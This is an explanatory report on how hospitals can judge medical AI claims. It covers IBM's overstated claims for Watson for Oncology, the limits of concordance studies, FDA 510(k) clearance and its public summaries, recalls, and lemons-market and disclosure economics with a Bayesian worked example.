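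IBM's reply also said that, "as reported in the state's finding", Watson had achieved 90% accuracy in supporting lung cancer decisions. In the audit passage, quoted by Ars Technica, MD Anderson's oncology staff told the auditors that an internal pilot had reached an accuracy "near 90 percent", but that the system needed significant updating before testing could resume. The auditors had not measured the accuracy themselves. IBM presented the staff's remark as an official finding and left out the need for updating. Neither the passage nor IBM's reply explains what counted as accurate, so a buyer could not have known whether the 90% referred to agreement with MD Anderson's doctors or to something else.

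### Watson for Oncology and its New York trainers

IBM told STAT that Chin's work was separate from Watson for Oncology. The distinction is fair, because Watson for Oncology did reach patients. In 2012, IBM agreed that Memorial Sloan Kettering (MSK) would train it, and hospitals began using it a few years later. A doctor or nurse entered a patient's details and clicked "Ask Watson", and the software sorted possible treatments into three groups: recommended, for consideration and not recommended.

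Scientific American describes Watson as essentially MSK "in a portable box". Its recommendations came from MSK's doctors, who told IBM's engineers which treatment they would prefer for each kind of patient. Watson also searched the literature and attached relevant articles, but these did not determine its advice.

In its press releases, IBM celebrated Memorial Sloan Kettering's role in training Watson, so buyers could have known about it. Some still believed that Watson drew on expertise from around the world. K. Adam Lee, a doctor at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, said the staff described Watson to patients as "a worldwide consultation". Robert Garrett, head of the New Jersey hospital group Hackensack Meridian, thought its database showed how doctors around the world treated colon cancer and what had worked best. IBM encouraged such beliefs. One of its sales representatives said Watson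 could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care. When STAT asked whether relying on one hospital biased the advice, Deborah DiSanzo, who ran IBM's Watson Health division, said the sheer amount of data removed the bias. IBM later said she had been talking about Watson in general.

MSK's reputation was evidence that the doctors who trained Watson were good, but it showed much less about how well the software had learned from them or whether their preferences suited patients in other countries. Andrew Seidman, one of MSK's lead trainers, defended the hospital's "bias" as the product of vast experience that doctors elsewhere lacked, particularly with rarer cancers. This is a reasonable argument for using Watson at a small hospital without specialists. But an MSK spokeswoman said that the tool was not equivalent to MSK's own care.

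IBM also cited the number of its customers. *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) quotes IBM's statement that 230 hospitals used "our oncology and genomics offerings", which had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients. The research firm Advisory Board told its hospital readers in *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018) that 230 hospitals used Watson for Oncology. Advisory Board may have misread IBM's number, which covered several products. Ten months earlier, just over 50 hospitals had agreements to use Watson for Oncology.

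Even a correct count would show only that IBM had sold the product. IBM could say that Watson had "supported" a patient's care even if Watson hadn't changed that care. STAT's reporters watched staff at Jupiter use Watson for a 73-year-old with lung cancer, and it recommended a chemotherapy that the oncologists had already identified.

### The 2018 documents

STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (July 2018) described two slide presentations from the summer of 2017. Andrew Norden, an oncologist and IBM Watson Health's deputy chief health officer, had shown them to colleagues, and they circulated widely among the division's managers. According to the slides, customers and IBM's own medical specialists had identified "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations".

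Norden largely blamed the training. One or two doctors had trained Watson for each type of cancer, using hypothetical patients instead of real ones. IBM had chosen the number of cases, which ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, without advice from statisticians. Yet in spring 2018 John Kelly, the senior vice president responsible for Watson, told an audience that it had "ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and results".

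Training on invented patients can be reasonable. MSK said it had started with historical cases, but that IBM found invented ones more suitable, partly because old records don't reflect the newest treatments. Some outside experts told STAT that the method could work if the invented patients resembled real ones. But it supports a more modest claim than training on real patients would, because a system that learns from doctors' answers about invented patients can only reproduce those doctors' preferences. It can't discover which treatments work, as a system that learns from thousands of real patients and their outcomes might.

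In the most alarming example in the slides, Watson recommended chemotherapy together with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab's label warns that the drug can cause fatal haemorrhage and that doctors should not give it to patients who are bleeding seriously. MSK said it believed the recommendation arose during system testing and did not concern a real patient.

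Nobody reported that Watson for Oncology had harmed a patient. STAT wrote that the documents did not mention harm. Morris, summarising STAT's report for Fortune, wrote that "no patients were harmed", but the evidence did not establish this because nobody had run a study that could have detected such harm.

At most hospitals, a specialist could recognise bad advice and ignore it. But UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia's capital had no oncologists, and its doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Nan Chen, who managed the Watson programme at a Thai hospital whose company owned most of UB Songdo, told STAT that the system was incredibly beneficial there. Without it, general doctors with little or no cancer training would have chosen the treatments. He may be right, but if Watson had recommended bevacizumab for a bleeding patient there, the doctors would have been less likely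 to notice the mistake.

IBM told Fortune that STAT's account was "not an accurate or timely representation". It said it had learned from customers' feedback and had released eleven software updates in the previous year, some of which added national treatment guidelines. Norden's slides were a year old by then, so IBM may have fixed some of the faults.

### Agreement with doctors

Most of the published evidence for Watson for Oncology came from concordance studies. Researchers asked Watson about a group of patients and counted how often its advice matched the decisions of the hospital's own doctors. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* collects results from several countries:

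| Country | Highest agreement | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| India | 96% (lung) | 81% (colon) |
| China | 97% (lung) | 79% (breast) |
| Thailand, past cases | 94% (rectal) | 56% (cervical) |
| Thailand, new cases | 95% (colon) | 63% (ovarian) |

Results also varied within one type of cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, a study of 250 patients in Shanghai, reported 91% agreement overall but 72% for stage II rectal cancer. The lowest figure comes from Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen, where doctors agreed with Watson in about 33% of cases. They never published the study, and the hospital decided not to buy the product.

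Concordance partly measured how closely local medicine resembled medicine in New York, so a low figure does not prove that Watson's advice was bad. The Danish doctors thought Watson relied too heavily on American research. In China the main reason for disagreement was cost, and in South Korea the national insurance system did not cover the treatment that Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. Taiwan uses the same guidelines as the United States, and a hospital leader there expected Watson's advice to be useful.

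It also depended on what counted as agreement. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, combined the results of nine studies from China, India and South Korea. Seven of them, covering 1,738 patients, reported which of Watson's groups contained the treatment that the doctors chose:

| Watson's view of the doctors' choice | Share of patients |
|---|---|
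| Recommended | 55% |
| For consideration | 29% |
| Not recommended | 10% |
| Not among Watson's options | 6% |

Watson and the doctors agreed in 84% of cases if treatments Watson labeled "for consideration" count as agreement, and in 55% if only those labeled "recommended" count. The higher figure includes cases where Watson rated a different treatment higher than the one the doctors chose.

Neither figure measures whether patients benefited. If Watson agrees with the doctors about 90 patients out of 100, those 90 receive the treatment they would have had anyway. Watson can improve or worsen treatment only for the other ten, and a concordance study doesn't test whose recommendations were right for them. Watson would score 90% whether its recommendations for those ten were all better than the doctors' or all dangerous.

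High agreement can still be useful evidence for some purposes. At Manipal Hospitals in India, a board of 20 doctors typically studied difficult cases for a week and then spent an hour discussing them. S.P. Somashekhar, an oncologist there, said that for every case the board discussed, there were five it had no time for. If Watson usually reached the board's conclusion in seconds, it might give those other patients something close to the board's advice, which would benefit them as long as someone caught its mistakes.

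To find out whether Watson helped patients, researchers would have to compare outcomes with and without it, preferably by assigning patients or hospitals at random. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, studied prognosis in gastric cancer retrospectively. In such a study, better survival among patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice would be hard to interpret, because these patients may have been healthier to begin with. Zhou and colleagues found that in colorectal cancer, agreement with Watson was higher for patients under 70 and those whose illness did not limit their daily activities.

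Many of the researchers also had a stake in the results. In September 2017, STAT found that, with one exception, every study of Watson for Oncology came from a paying customer, had IBM staff among its authors, or both. Later papers had similar ties. Uhn Lee, who ran the Watson programme at Gil Medical Center in South Korea, co-authored the hospital's gastric cancer study, *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology among Patients* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019). IBM Watson Health staff helped write a Thai study, *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021). Such ties do not make the results wrong, and hospitals with Watson were the obvious places to study it.

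In his slides, Norden criticized the concordance studies more harshly than most outside critics did. He described them as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely" and predicted that sophisticated customers would want evidence of better care or lower costs, which the system was unlikely to deliver in its current form. He nevertheless advised against a rigorous study at that point, because IBM was already selling the product and the results could be "embarrassing at best".

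In public he argued that a trial was unnecessary, asking STAT's reporters whether anyone had ever run a randomised trial of parachutes. But a parachute's effect is obvious, whereas only a few more patients in every hundred may survive on one chemotherapy plan than on another, and no doctor can see that difference without a careful comparison.

IBM never published a trial that settled the question before it shelved Watson for Oncology at the end of 2020. In January 2022 the investment firm Francisco Partners (2022) announced that it would buy data and analytics businesses from Watson Health. IBM kept its core Watson technology. The reported price was more than $1 billion, according to Ridley in *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*.

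### What IBM overstated and what buyers did not ask

IBM's clearest overstatement was about the training data. Product information on its website in February 2017 referred to "thousands of historical cases", although the system was learning from hundreds of invented patients for each type of cancer. IBM also exaggerated its customers' satisfaction. In June 2017 DiSanzo told STAT that doctors would revolt if she took Watson away, but that same month Norden presented doctors' complaints to colleagues. Buyers had little chance of discovering either the invented patients or the complaints.

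Talking to existing customers might not have helped buyers either. According to STAT, doctors at hospitals that were helping to promote Watson told IBM executives privately that it was not useful for treating patients. A hospital that has publicized its purchase has a reason to keep quiet about its disappointment, so a vendor's reference customers may be the least likely to warn other buyers.

Buyers could have seen that the evidence was thin without access to IBM's internal slides. Anyone who searched the medical journals in 2017 would have found no independent study of whether Watson for Oncology improved care. In a 2018 article, Advisory Board suggested asking whether a product has a track record with similar patients, and whether the vendor can show that it works on the hospital's own data before the hospital fully commits. Buyers could have asked these questions at the time. The doctors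 in Copenhagen compared Watson's advice with their own decisions, disliked the result and did not buy the product.

Other buyers had reasons to want Watson that did not depend on its accuracy. Lee at Gil Medical Center told STAT that since AI was bound to spread through medicine, his hospital might as well start early. That reasoning would apply equally to a competitor's product. A doctor at Jupiter, quoted in Norden's slides, told IBM that the hospital could not use Watson for most cases. "We bought it for marketing", the doctor said, and in the hope that IBM would eventually achieve its vision. One doctor's remark does not establish why Jupiter's managers signed the contract. But a hospital that buys Watson for marketing has little reason to test it and an incentive to repeat IBM's claims to patients, who are even less able to check them.

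## What regulatory clearance tells a buyer of medical AI

A hospital that distrusts a vendor's figures may look for an official judgement instead. In the United States, companies generally need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell medical devices, which include many kinds of clinical software. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counts more than 1,600 AI devices with this permission.

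The word "approved" in that title is common but wrong for nearly all of the devices. Most have clearance, which means the FDA found them equivalent to a device already on the market. Under a federal rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification*, clearance "does not in any way denote official approval of the device", and a company that creates the opposite impression is breaking the law. *Avoiding Misbranding* (2022), from the law firm Goodwin, describes warning letters the FDA sent to companies for calling cleared or merely registered devices approved.

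### How the 510(k) route works

US law sorts medical devices into three classes according to how much regulation they need. A new device starts in Class III, the strictest, unless the FDA finds it equivalent to a device in a lower class. Most AI products avoid Class III by means of a 510(k), a notification named after a section of the law. *The 510(k) Program* (2014), the FDA's guidance on these decisions, describes a process with roughly these steps:

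1. The manufacturer chooses a predicate, a device that is or was legally on sale in the United States. It sends the FDA a comparison at least 90 days before it plans to start selling.
2. The FDA decides whether the new device has the same intended use as the predicate. If not, the two are not equivalent.
3. The FDA compares the technology. If the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, the devices are not equivalent.
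4. Where the technology differs but the questions are the same, the FDA uses performance data to judge whether the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.
5. The FDA either clears the device for sale or leaves it in Class III. According to AdvaMed's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2021), a guide from the industry's trade body, a rejected company can appeal.

The performance data does not have to come from a study that follows patients. For example, the maker of a program that reads X-rays can test it on stored images.

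Equivalence is a comparison, so its value to a buyer depends on the predicate. If an older program finds 80% of collapsed lungs, a new one that also finds 80% may well pass, but a buyer who doesn't know the first figure learns little from the clearance. The predicate can even be a product that is no longer sold, as the FDA explains in *How to Find and Effectively Use Predicate Devices*. About a third of AI devices cleared through this route descend from devices without AI, according to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025).

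Lin and colleagues also warn that small risks could build up over generations of predicates. Suppose each new program is two percentage points less sensitive than the one before, a difference too small for a test on 300 patients to detect reliably. After five generations, sensitivity would have fallen by ten points, although every program looked equivalent to its predecessor. Nobody has shown how often this happens in practice.

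There are two other main routes. The last column below shows how many of the 691 AI devices in Lin and colleagues' review took each route.

| Route | Type of device | What the manufacturer has to show | AI devices, 1995 to July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Similar to one already marketed | It is as safe and effective as the predicate | 668 |
| De Novo | New type, low to moderate risk | It is safe and effective in its own right | 20 |
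| Premarket approval | High risk (Class III) | Clinical evidence that it is safe and effective | 3 |

De Novo review gives a buyer somewhat more information. The FDA's public summaries included a safety assessment for 11 of the 20 De Novo devices (55%), but for only 27% of those with a 510(k). A De Novo device can then serve as a predicate, so its competitors may only need to show that their devices are substantially equivalent to it.

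### Clinical software that needs no clearance

In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. The FDA explains its current reading of the law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments or continuous measurements such as a heart tracing.
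- It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
- It offers recommendations to a health professional without replacing that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA issued its revised guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026 and made a small correction on 29 January. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave a single answer or a risk score for a particular disease. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA was adding conditions the law didn't contain. The FDA now says it won't enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation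 if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

According to examples in the guidance, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a company doesn't need clearance to sell a program that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does need clearance if the program predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA doesn't say at what point between these two cases a program starts to need clearance. Buyers who look up the rule may also find the old version, because the FDA's online questionnaire, *Is the Software Function Intended to Provide Clinical Decision Support?*, still lists risk scores among the functions that fail the test.

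An alarm for stroke or sepsis still counts as a medical device, partly because staff have too little time to review its reasoning. This seems to cover alarms like Epic's, so a hospital can reasonably ask the vendor for a clearance number or an explanation of why it has none. Software that ranks chemotherapy drugs can be exempt if doctors have time to examine the studies behind the ranking. A product like Watson for Oncology might therefore need no clearance, though Watson's rankings came from the preferences of doctors in New York, which users could not look up as they could a study.

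The FDA recommends that vendors of exempt software describe their data and validation results to users, but it does not review the product before sale. Gonzalez and Newberger think the agency has at times been too strict with low-risk software, but they warn that risk scores and suggested diagnoses may endanger patients if nobody has validated them properly. A vendor's claim that its product needs no clearance may be correct, but it is not evidence that the product is accurate.

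Some rules are still unsettled. The day after issuing the January guidance, the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices (Sheppard Mullin, *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, 2026). In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

### Gaps in the public summaries

The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence behind its decisions. Lin and colleagues read the summaries for all 691 devices and recorded what was missing.

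| Information | Summaries without it |
|---|---|
| Demographics of the people in the test | 660 (96%) |
| Positive predictive value | 648 (94%) |
| Number of test sites | 564 (82%) |
| Sensitivity | 525 (76%) |
| Sample size | 368 (53%) |
| Study design | 323 (47%) |

Sensitivity may not be a meaningful measure for some devices on the FDA's list, such as whole scanners and software that sharpens images, so its absence from a summary isn't always a fault. But buyers of almost any device would probably want to know how many people were in the test. Where summaries gave a sample size, the median was 300 and the range was 5 to 374,160. Of the 368 devices with a stated study design, six had a randomised trial.

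Manufacturers may have sent the FDA evidence that the summaries omit, although Lin and colleagues expect the summaries to include most of the important data. An FDA reviewer may therefore have cleared a product for good reasons that a hospital cannot see. The hospital can trust the reviewer's decision, but it can't tell from such a summary how the product will perform on its own patients.

Vendors' marketing does not always match the FDA clearance summaries. *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) compared the two for 119 software-heavy devices cleared through 510(k) applications between November 2021 and March 2022. It classed 15 devices (12.6%) as discrepant, because the company's website claimed AI or used related terms while neither the FDA's summary nor its list of AI devices identified the device as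 using AI. Another eight (6.7%) were contentious, meaning their marketing only hinted at AI with words such as "smart". One discrepant product was NovaGuide 2, an ultrasound system that measures blood flow in the brain. Its advertising promised "cutting-edge AI", but its summary mentioned only an algorithm.

The 12.6% figure understates the problem among products sold as AI, because 52 of the 119 devices were not described as AI in either place. Without those, 15 of 67 devices (22%) were discrepant. But Clark and colleagues did not compare accuracy figures, so their results don't show how often vendors exaggerate performance. A summary might also leave out an AI component that the FDA did examine. The researchers often could not get marketing material without asking for a sales demonstration, so they may have missed claims that buyers hear in person.

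### Recalls of cleared devices

Some of the faults that clearance misses should show up later as recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, many of them more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error.

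Recalls tended to come early, with 43% in the first year after clearance, about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. Many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall, which could explain the high share, but the pattern held when Lee and colleagues allowed for different lengths of follow-up. They estimated that about 3.4% of devices had a recall within one year and 8.2% within five, so roughly two fifths of the five-year risk fell in the first year.

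Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020. The missing validation may not have caused the recalls. A scanner has more parts that can fail than a program that reads its images, and its maker may have less reason to run a clinical study. Lin and colleagues list recalls for short battery life and misplaced grease, which no test of an algorithm would have prevented. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls, perhaps because more people use their products and notice faults.

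A lack of reported harm is also weak evidence that a product works well. Lin and colleagues found reports of harm or malfunction for only 36 of the 691 devices they studied, including 30 injuries and one death, but the database that collects these reports is known to miss many events. If a program misses a tumour, the doctor may not find out for years, and may not think to report the software then.

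### Three devices out of 1,357

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) covers devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Its title suggests that almost nobody has checked whether these products help patients. Only 34 of the devices were linked to a registered trial, and 12 of those had results published in a journal. Radiology accounted for 1,059 devices but only three of the linked trials.

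The figure of three depends on how the researchers searched. They used software to extract trial registration numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summary pages, then sorted the trials by primary endpoint, the main result each was designed to measure. They counted a trial as patient-centred if its primary endpoint was an outcome such as death, serious illness, readmission or quality of life. Of the 34 trials, 28 mainly measured accuracy or another indirect outcome, three measured effects on workflow, and three were patient-centred.

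This method would miss unregistered studies, trials that recorded deaths as a secondary result, and, usually, trials that began after the FDA had written its summary. The researchers also ran an automated search for published outcome studies, but acknowledge that their approach may not capture all validation work. Three is therefore better read as a minimum. Even ten times that number would be about 2% of the devices. The count also refers to trials that measured patient outcomes, whether or not they found an improvement.

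### The case for clearing devices without outcome trials

The present route gets lower-risk tools to patients sooner, and recalls are uncommon. Lin and colleagues note that AI devices had lower rates of recalls and reported harm than devices without AI that took the same route, such as surgical and implantable products. Even a limited review gives a buyer more assurance than a brochure, and the FDA describes its work on the listed devices as a "focused review" of overall safety and effectiveness, in a statement quoted in AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*.

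Many products can be shown to be useful without an outcome trial. If doctors already know how to use a measurement, such as the volume of a heart chamber, it is enough to show that a program takes it as well as a specialist does, and faster. But an alarm helps only if it prompts staff to do something they would not otherwise have done, and Epic's first sepsis alarm seldom did that at Michigan. Neither good accuracy nor clearance would establish that an alarm saves lives.

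Outcome trials can be very large. If a tool reduced deaths among hospital patients from 5% to 4%, a trial would need about 6,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the usual sample-size formula. Abulibdeh and colleagues, who want more trials, concede that a vendor may have replaced the software by the time such a trial ends.

Some researchers have proposed allowing products onto the market early and requiring better evidence later. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirmatory data. Abulibdeh and colleagues would require a study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, followed by an outcome trial of at least 2,000 patients at several hospitals. A trial of 2,000 would be far too small to detect the fall in deaths in the example above, so manufacturers of many products would have to measure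 more common outcomes, such as complications or readmissions.

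## How buyers judge a claim they cannot check

A hospital that has read both the brochure and the clearance summary may still not know how well a product will work on its own patients. The vendor usually knows more, a gap economists call information asymmetry. The buyer has to rely on indirect evidence of quality, such as the seller's name, the price or the general reputation of AI products.

### The market for lemons

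*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to show what can happen in such a market. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car. Owners know how good their cars are and buyers don't, so good and bad cars have to sell at the same price. Buyers will pay only what the average car is worth, so the owners of good cars keep them. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars drop out too.

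In his numerical version, the quality of the cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth its quality to its owner and 1.5 times that to a buyer, so if everyone knew the quality, trade would benefit both sides. Suppose the price is 1. Only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. If the price falls to 0.75, the average quality falls to 0.375, which is worth about 0.56 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth three quarters of the price to a buyer, so nobody buys.

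The hospital market for AI has not collapsed. One reason may be that an extra copy of a program costs very little to supply, so a vendor that already has a good product will keep selling it at a price that the owner of a good used car would refuse. The damage is more likely to come earlier, when vendors decide how much to spend on quality. Akerlof points out that when buyers judge by an average, the rewards for a good product go mostly to sellers as a group. A company that tests its sepsis alarm for a year improves the reputation of all sepsis alarms, so its careless competitors benefit too.

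The model also assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell, which is only partly true of AI. Epic's deterioration index performed much better at some hospitals than at others, and Epic could hardly have told each hospital in advance how well it would work there. Workado had never tested its detector on marketing copy. A vendor can be sincerely wrong about how its product will perform in a new setting, and the buyer may know more about the patients or documents involved.

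Akerlof lists several institutions that reduce the problem, including guarantees, brand names and professional licences. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller. Disappointed customers can punish a brand by avoiding its other products, but they first have to notice that the product failed. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, observe that a hospital patient may find it hard to tell whether the medical staff caused a bad outcome. Hospitals have the same difficulty judging a sepsis alarm, because some patients die even when staff receive a prompt warning. Buyers may also trust a product because of its brand when the brand is weak evidence of that product's quality, as they did when Watson moved from a quiz show to cancer care.

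### Unraveling, or why good sellers should speak up

The obvious solution for sellers of good products is to prove their products' quality. *Unraveling* is the argument that nearly all sellers will do this even if no law requires it. Dranove and Jin trace the best-known version to the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who published it separately in 1981.

In a simple example, four vendors sell alarms that catch 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of cases, and each can prove its figure at no cost. If they all stay silent, buyers expect the average, 75%, so the vendor with 90% gains by publishing. Buyers then expect 70% from the other three, so the vendor with 80% publishes too. The last two average 65%, which gives the vendor with 70% a reason to publish. Buyers can then infer that the one vendor still silent has the worst alarm.

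The argument holds only if buyers draw that conclusion and sellers can prove their quality cheaply on a single scale.

Proving a claim costs money, so a vendor may stay silent even if its product isn't the worst. Suppose each percentage point of sensitivity adds $1,000 to what a buyer will pay, and an outside study costs $8,000. The vendors with 90% and 80% still gain by publishing. The vendor with 70% would raise its price by only $5,000, from the value of a 65% alarm (the average of the two lowest) to that of a 70% one, so it stays silent, as does the vendor with 60%. A buyer who assumes that silence means 60% will underrate the better of the two. This particularly affects small companies, which have few sales to spread the cost of a study over. Forcing everyone to publish may not help, since a vendor that must reveal every result has a reason to run fewer tests. Dranove and Jin give the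 example of a drug company that might limit its studies of side effects.

**Buyers often don't hold silence against the seller.** *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple laboratory game. Senders mostly revealed their private information when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, at least without repeated feedback. A hospital that buys a sepsis alarm once in several years gets little feedback of this kind. It would also struggle to punish silence about positive predictive value, which 94% of the FDA's public summaries leave out. A buyer who assumed the worst each time would reject almost every device.

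**Sellers have other reasons to keep quiet.** Dranove and Jin note that cigarette makers were all reluctant to discuss long-term harm, even if some cigarettes were less harmful than others, because the subject could put people off smoking altogether. The vendor of an unusually reliable note-writing tool might hesitate to advertise how rarely it invents a symptom if most customers did not know that such tools invent symptoms. A vendor with an excellent result this year may also worry that customers will expect it to publish next year's result, which could be worse.

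**Sellers choose which results to show.** Each alarm in the four-vendor example has one true figure, but a real product's results vary with the hospital and the definition of the disease. Suppose an alarm's AUROC averages 0.75 across hospitals and varies in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the vendor tests it at three hospitals and publishes the best result, that result will average 0.79. With ten hospitals, it will average 0.83. Buyers could correct for this if they knew how many tests the vendor had run, but the published result doesn't include that number.

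*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an informed sender tried to influence a receiver by showing verifiable evidence chosen from a larger pool. The results suggest that the choice of evidence often distorts communication more than the withholding of evidence does. Some receivers also made too little allowance for this selection. Buyers who demand proof of every figure can therefore still get a wrong overall picture, even if each figure passes the check.

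*Disclosure of Hard vs. Soft Information* (Bertomeu and Marinovic, 2011) models managers who report on their firm's value. An outsider can certify some of the information, called hard, but nobody can guarantee that the rest, called soft, is true. In the model, managers may not have all the hard information certified even when certification is free, and untruthful managers are more likely to have it certified than truthful ones. If AI vendors behave similarly, a certified accuracy figure is no reason to believe their uncertified promises about staff savings. The model is about company reporting, though, not software sales.

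### What a favourable claim is worth

Buyers therefore see claims from good and bad vendors alike. How far a claim should raise their confidence follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

P(good | claim) = (1 − λ)γ / ((1 − λ)γ + λβ)

The left side is the probability that a product is good given that its vendor makes the claim. λ is the share of products that are bad, γ is the chance that a good product's vendor can make the claim, and β is the chance that a bad product's vendor can make it.

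Suppose that 40 of 100 products are good and 60 are bad. If every good product can carry the claim (γ = 1) and a third of the bad ones can too (β = 1/3), a buyer will see the claim on 60 products, 40 good and 20 bad. The claim should therefore raise the buyer's confidence that a product is good from 40% to 40/60, or 67%. This is the same calculation as the positive predictive value of an alarm, with good products in place of ill patients.

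| Share of bad products | Belief before the claim | After it, if a tenth of bad products can make it | If a third can | If all can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 96% | 87.5% | 70% |
| 60% | 40% | 87% | 67% | 40% |
| 90% | 10% | 53% | 25% | 10% |

The last column shows a claim that carries no information. When γ and β are both 1, the formula reduces to 1 − λ, which is what the buyer believed before the claim. Puffery is an example, since any vendor can call its product "revolutionary". The same happens whenever γ and β are equal, even if both are small. If half of the good vendors and half of the bad ones advertise a hospital partnership, the buyer learns nothing about quality from the partnership.

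In the column for a third, the claim triples the odds that the product is good, whatever the starting point. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would triple them again, raising the probability in the bottom row from 25% to 50%. Repeating the claim doesn't count as a second piece of evidence, since a vendor that can make a claim once can repeat it. A brochure, a salesperson and a satisfied customer may all rely on the same test result.

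A missing claim can also be informative. If every good vendor makes the claim (γ = 1), a product without it must be bad. But suppose that 60 products in 100 are again bad, and that a fifth of good vendors cannot afford the study behind the claim. Of the 48 products without the claim, eight are good, so the buyer should still give such a product a 17% chance of being good.

Buyers seldom know λ or β. The formula is still useful because it draws attention to how easily a bad product could have earned the same claim, which buyers can often investigate. For example, a bad product can more easily match a good one's sensitivity when the vendor chooses the test data than when the hospital tests it on its own patients.

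### An experiment with 330 users

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people behave in a market built on this formula. The study recruited 330 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person made 30 decisions: ten on whether a patch of skin looked cancerous, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. They learned immediately whether the answer was correct, earned 30 coins if it was, and then saw a new set of ten systems.

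Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, and the researchers did not tell participants how many. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and for a third of the bad ones. Those high-scoring bad systems did well in testing but failed in use, much like Workado's detector outside academic text. Each of these six conditions had 50 participants. A seventh group of 30 faced nine bad systems but also saw a score for the quality of each system's training data, which was enough to identify the good one with certainty.

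From earlier studies, Erlei and colleagues assumed that people would get 55% of the answers right by themselves, worth 16.5 coins per decision. A good system earns 27 coins on average and a bad one 4.5. The formula then gives the average gain or loss from delegating, for somebody who uses the accuracy scores properly. (The paper's own table of these payoffs differs from its formula in the 30% and 90% markets, but not in which choices pay.)

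| Share of bad systems | Gain per decision, names only | Gain per decision, accuracy shown | Decisions delegated, both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +3.75 | +7.69 | 60% |
| 60% | −3.00 | +3.00 | 48% |
| 90% | −9.75 | −6.38 | 33% |

A typical participant should have delegated every decision in the first market and none in the last. People delegated less as bad systems became more common, but the change was much too small, so they underused AI when bad systems were rare and overused it when bad systems were common. Some delegation in the last market was sensible at the start, because people without scores could only learn how bad the systems were by trying them. Yet they learned little from 30 rounds of immediate feedback. They kept overestimating the number of bad systems where there were few and underestimating it where there were many.

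Seeing the accuracy score did not significantly change how often people delegated, even in the market with 60% bad systems, where the score turned delegation from a loss into a gain. It did help them choose better systems. When 30% of systems were bad, people who saw the score earned 36 more coins per ten decisions, equivalent to 1.2 more correct answers. They earned 24 more coins when 60% were bad and eight more when 90% were bad, though the last difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

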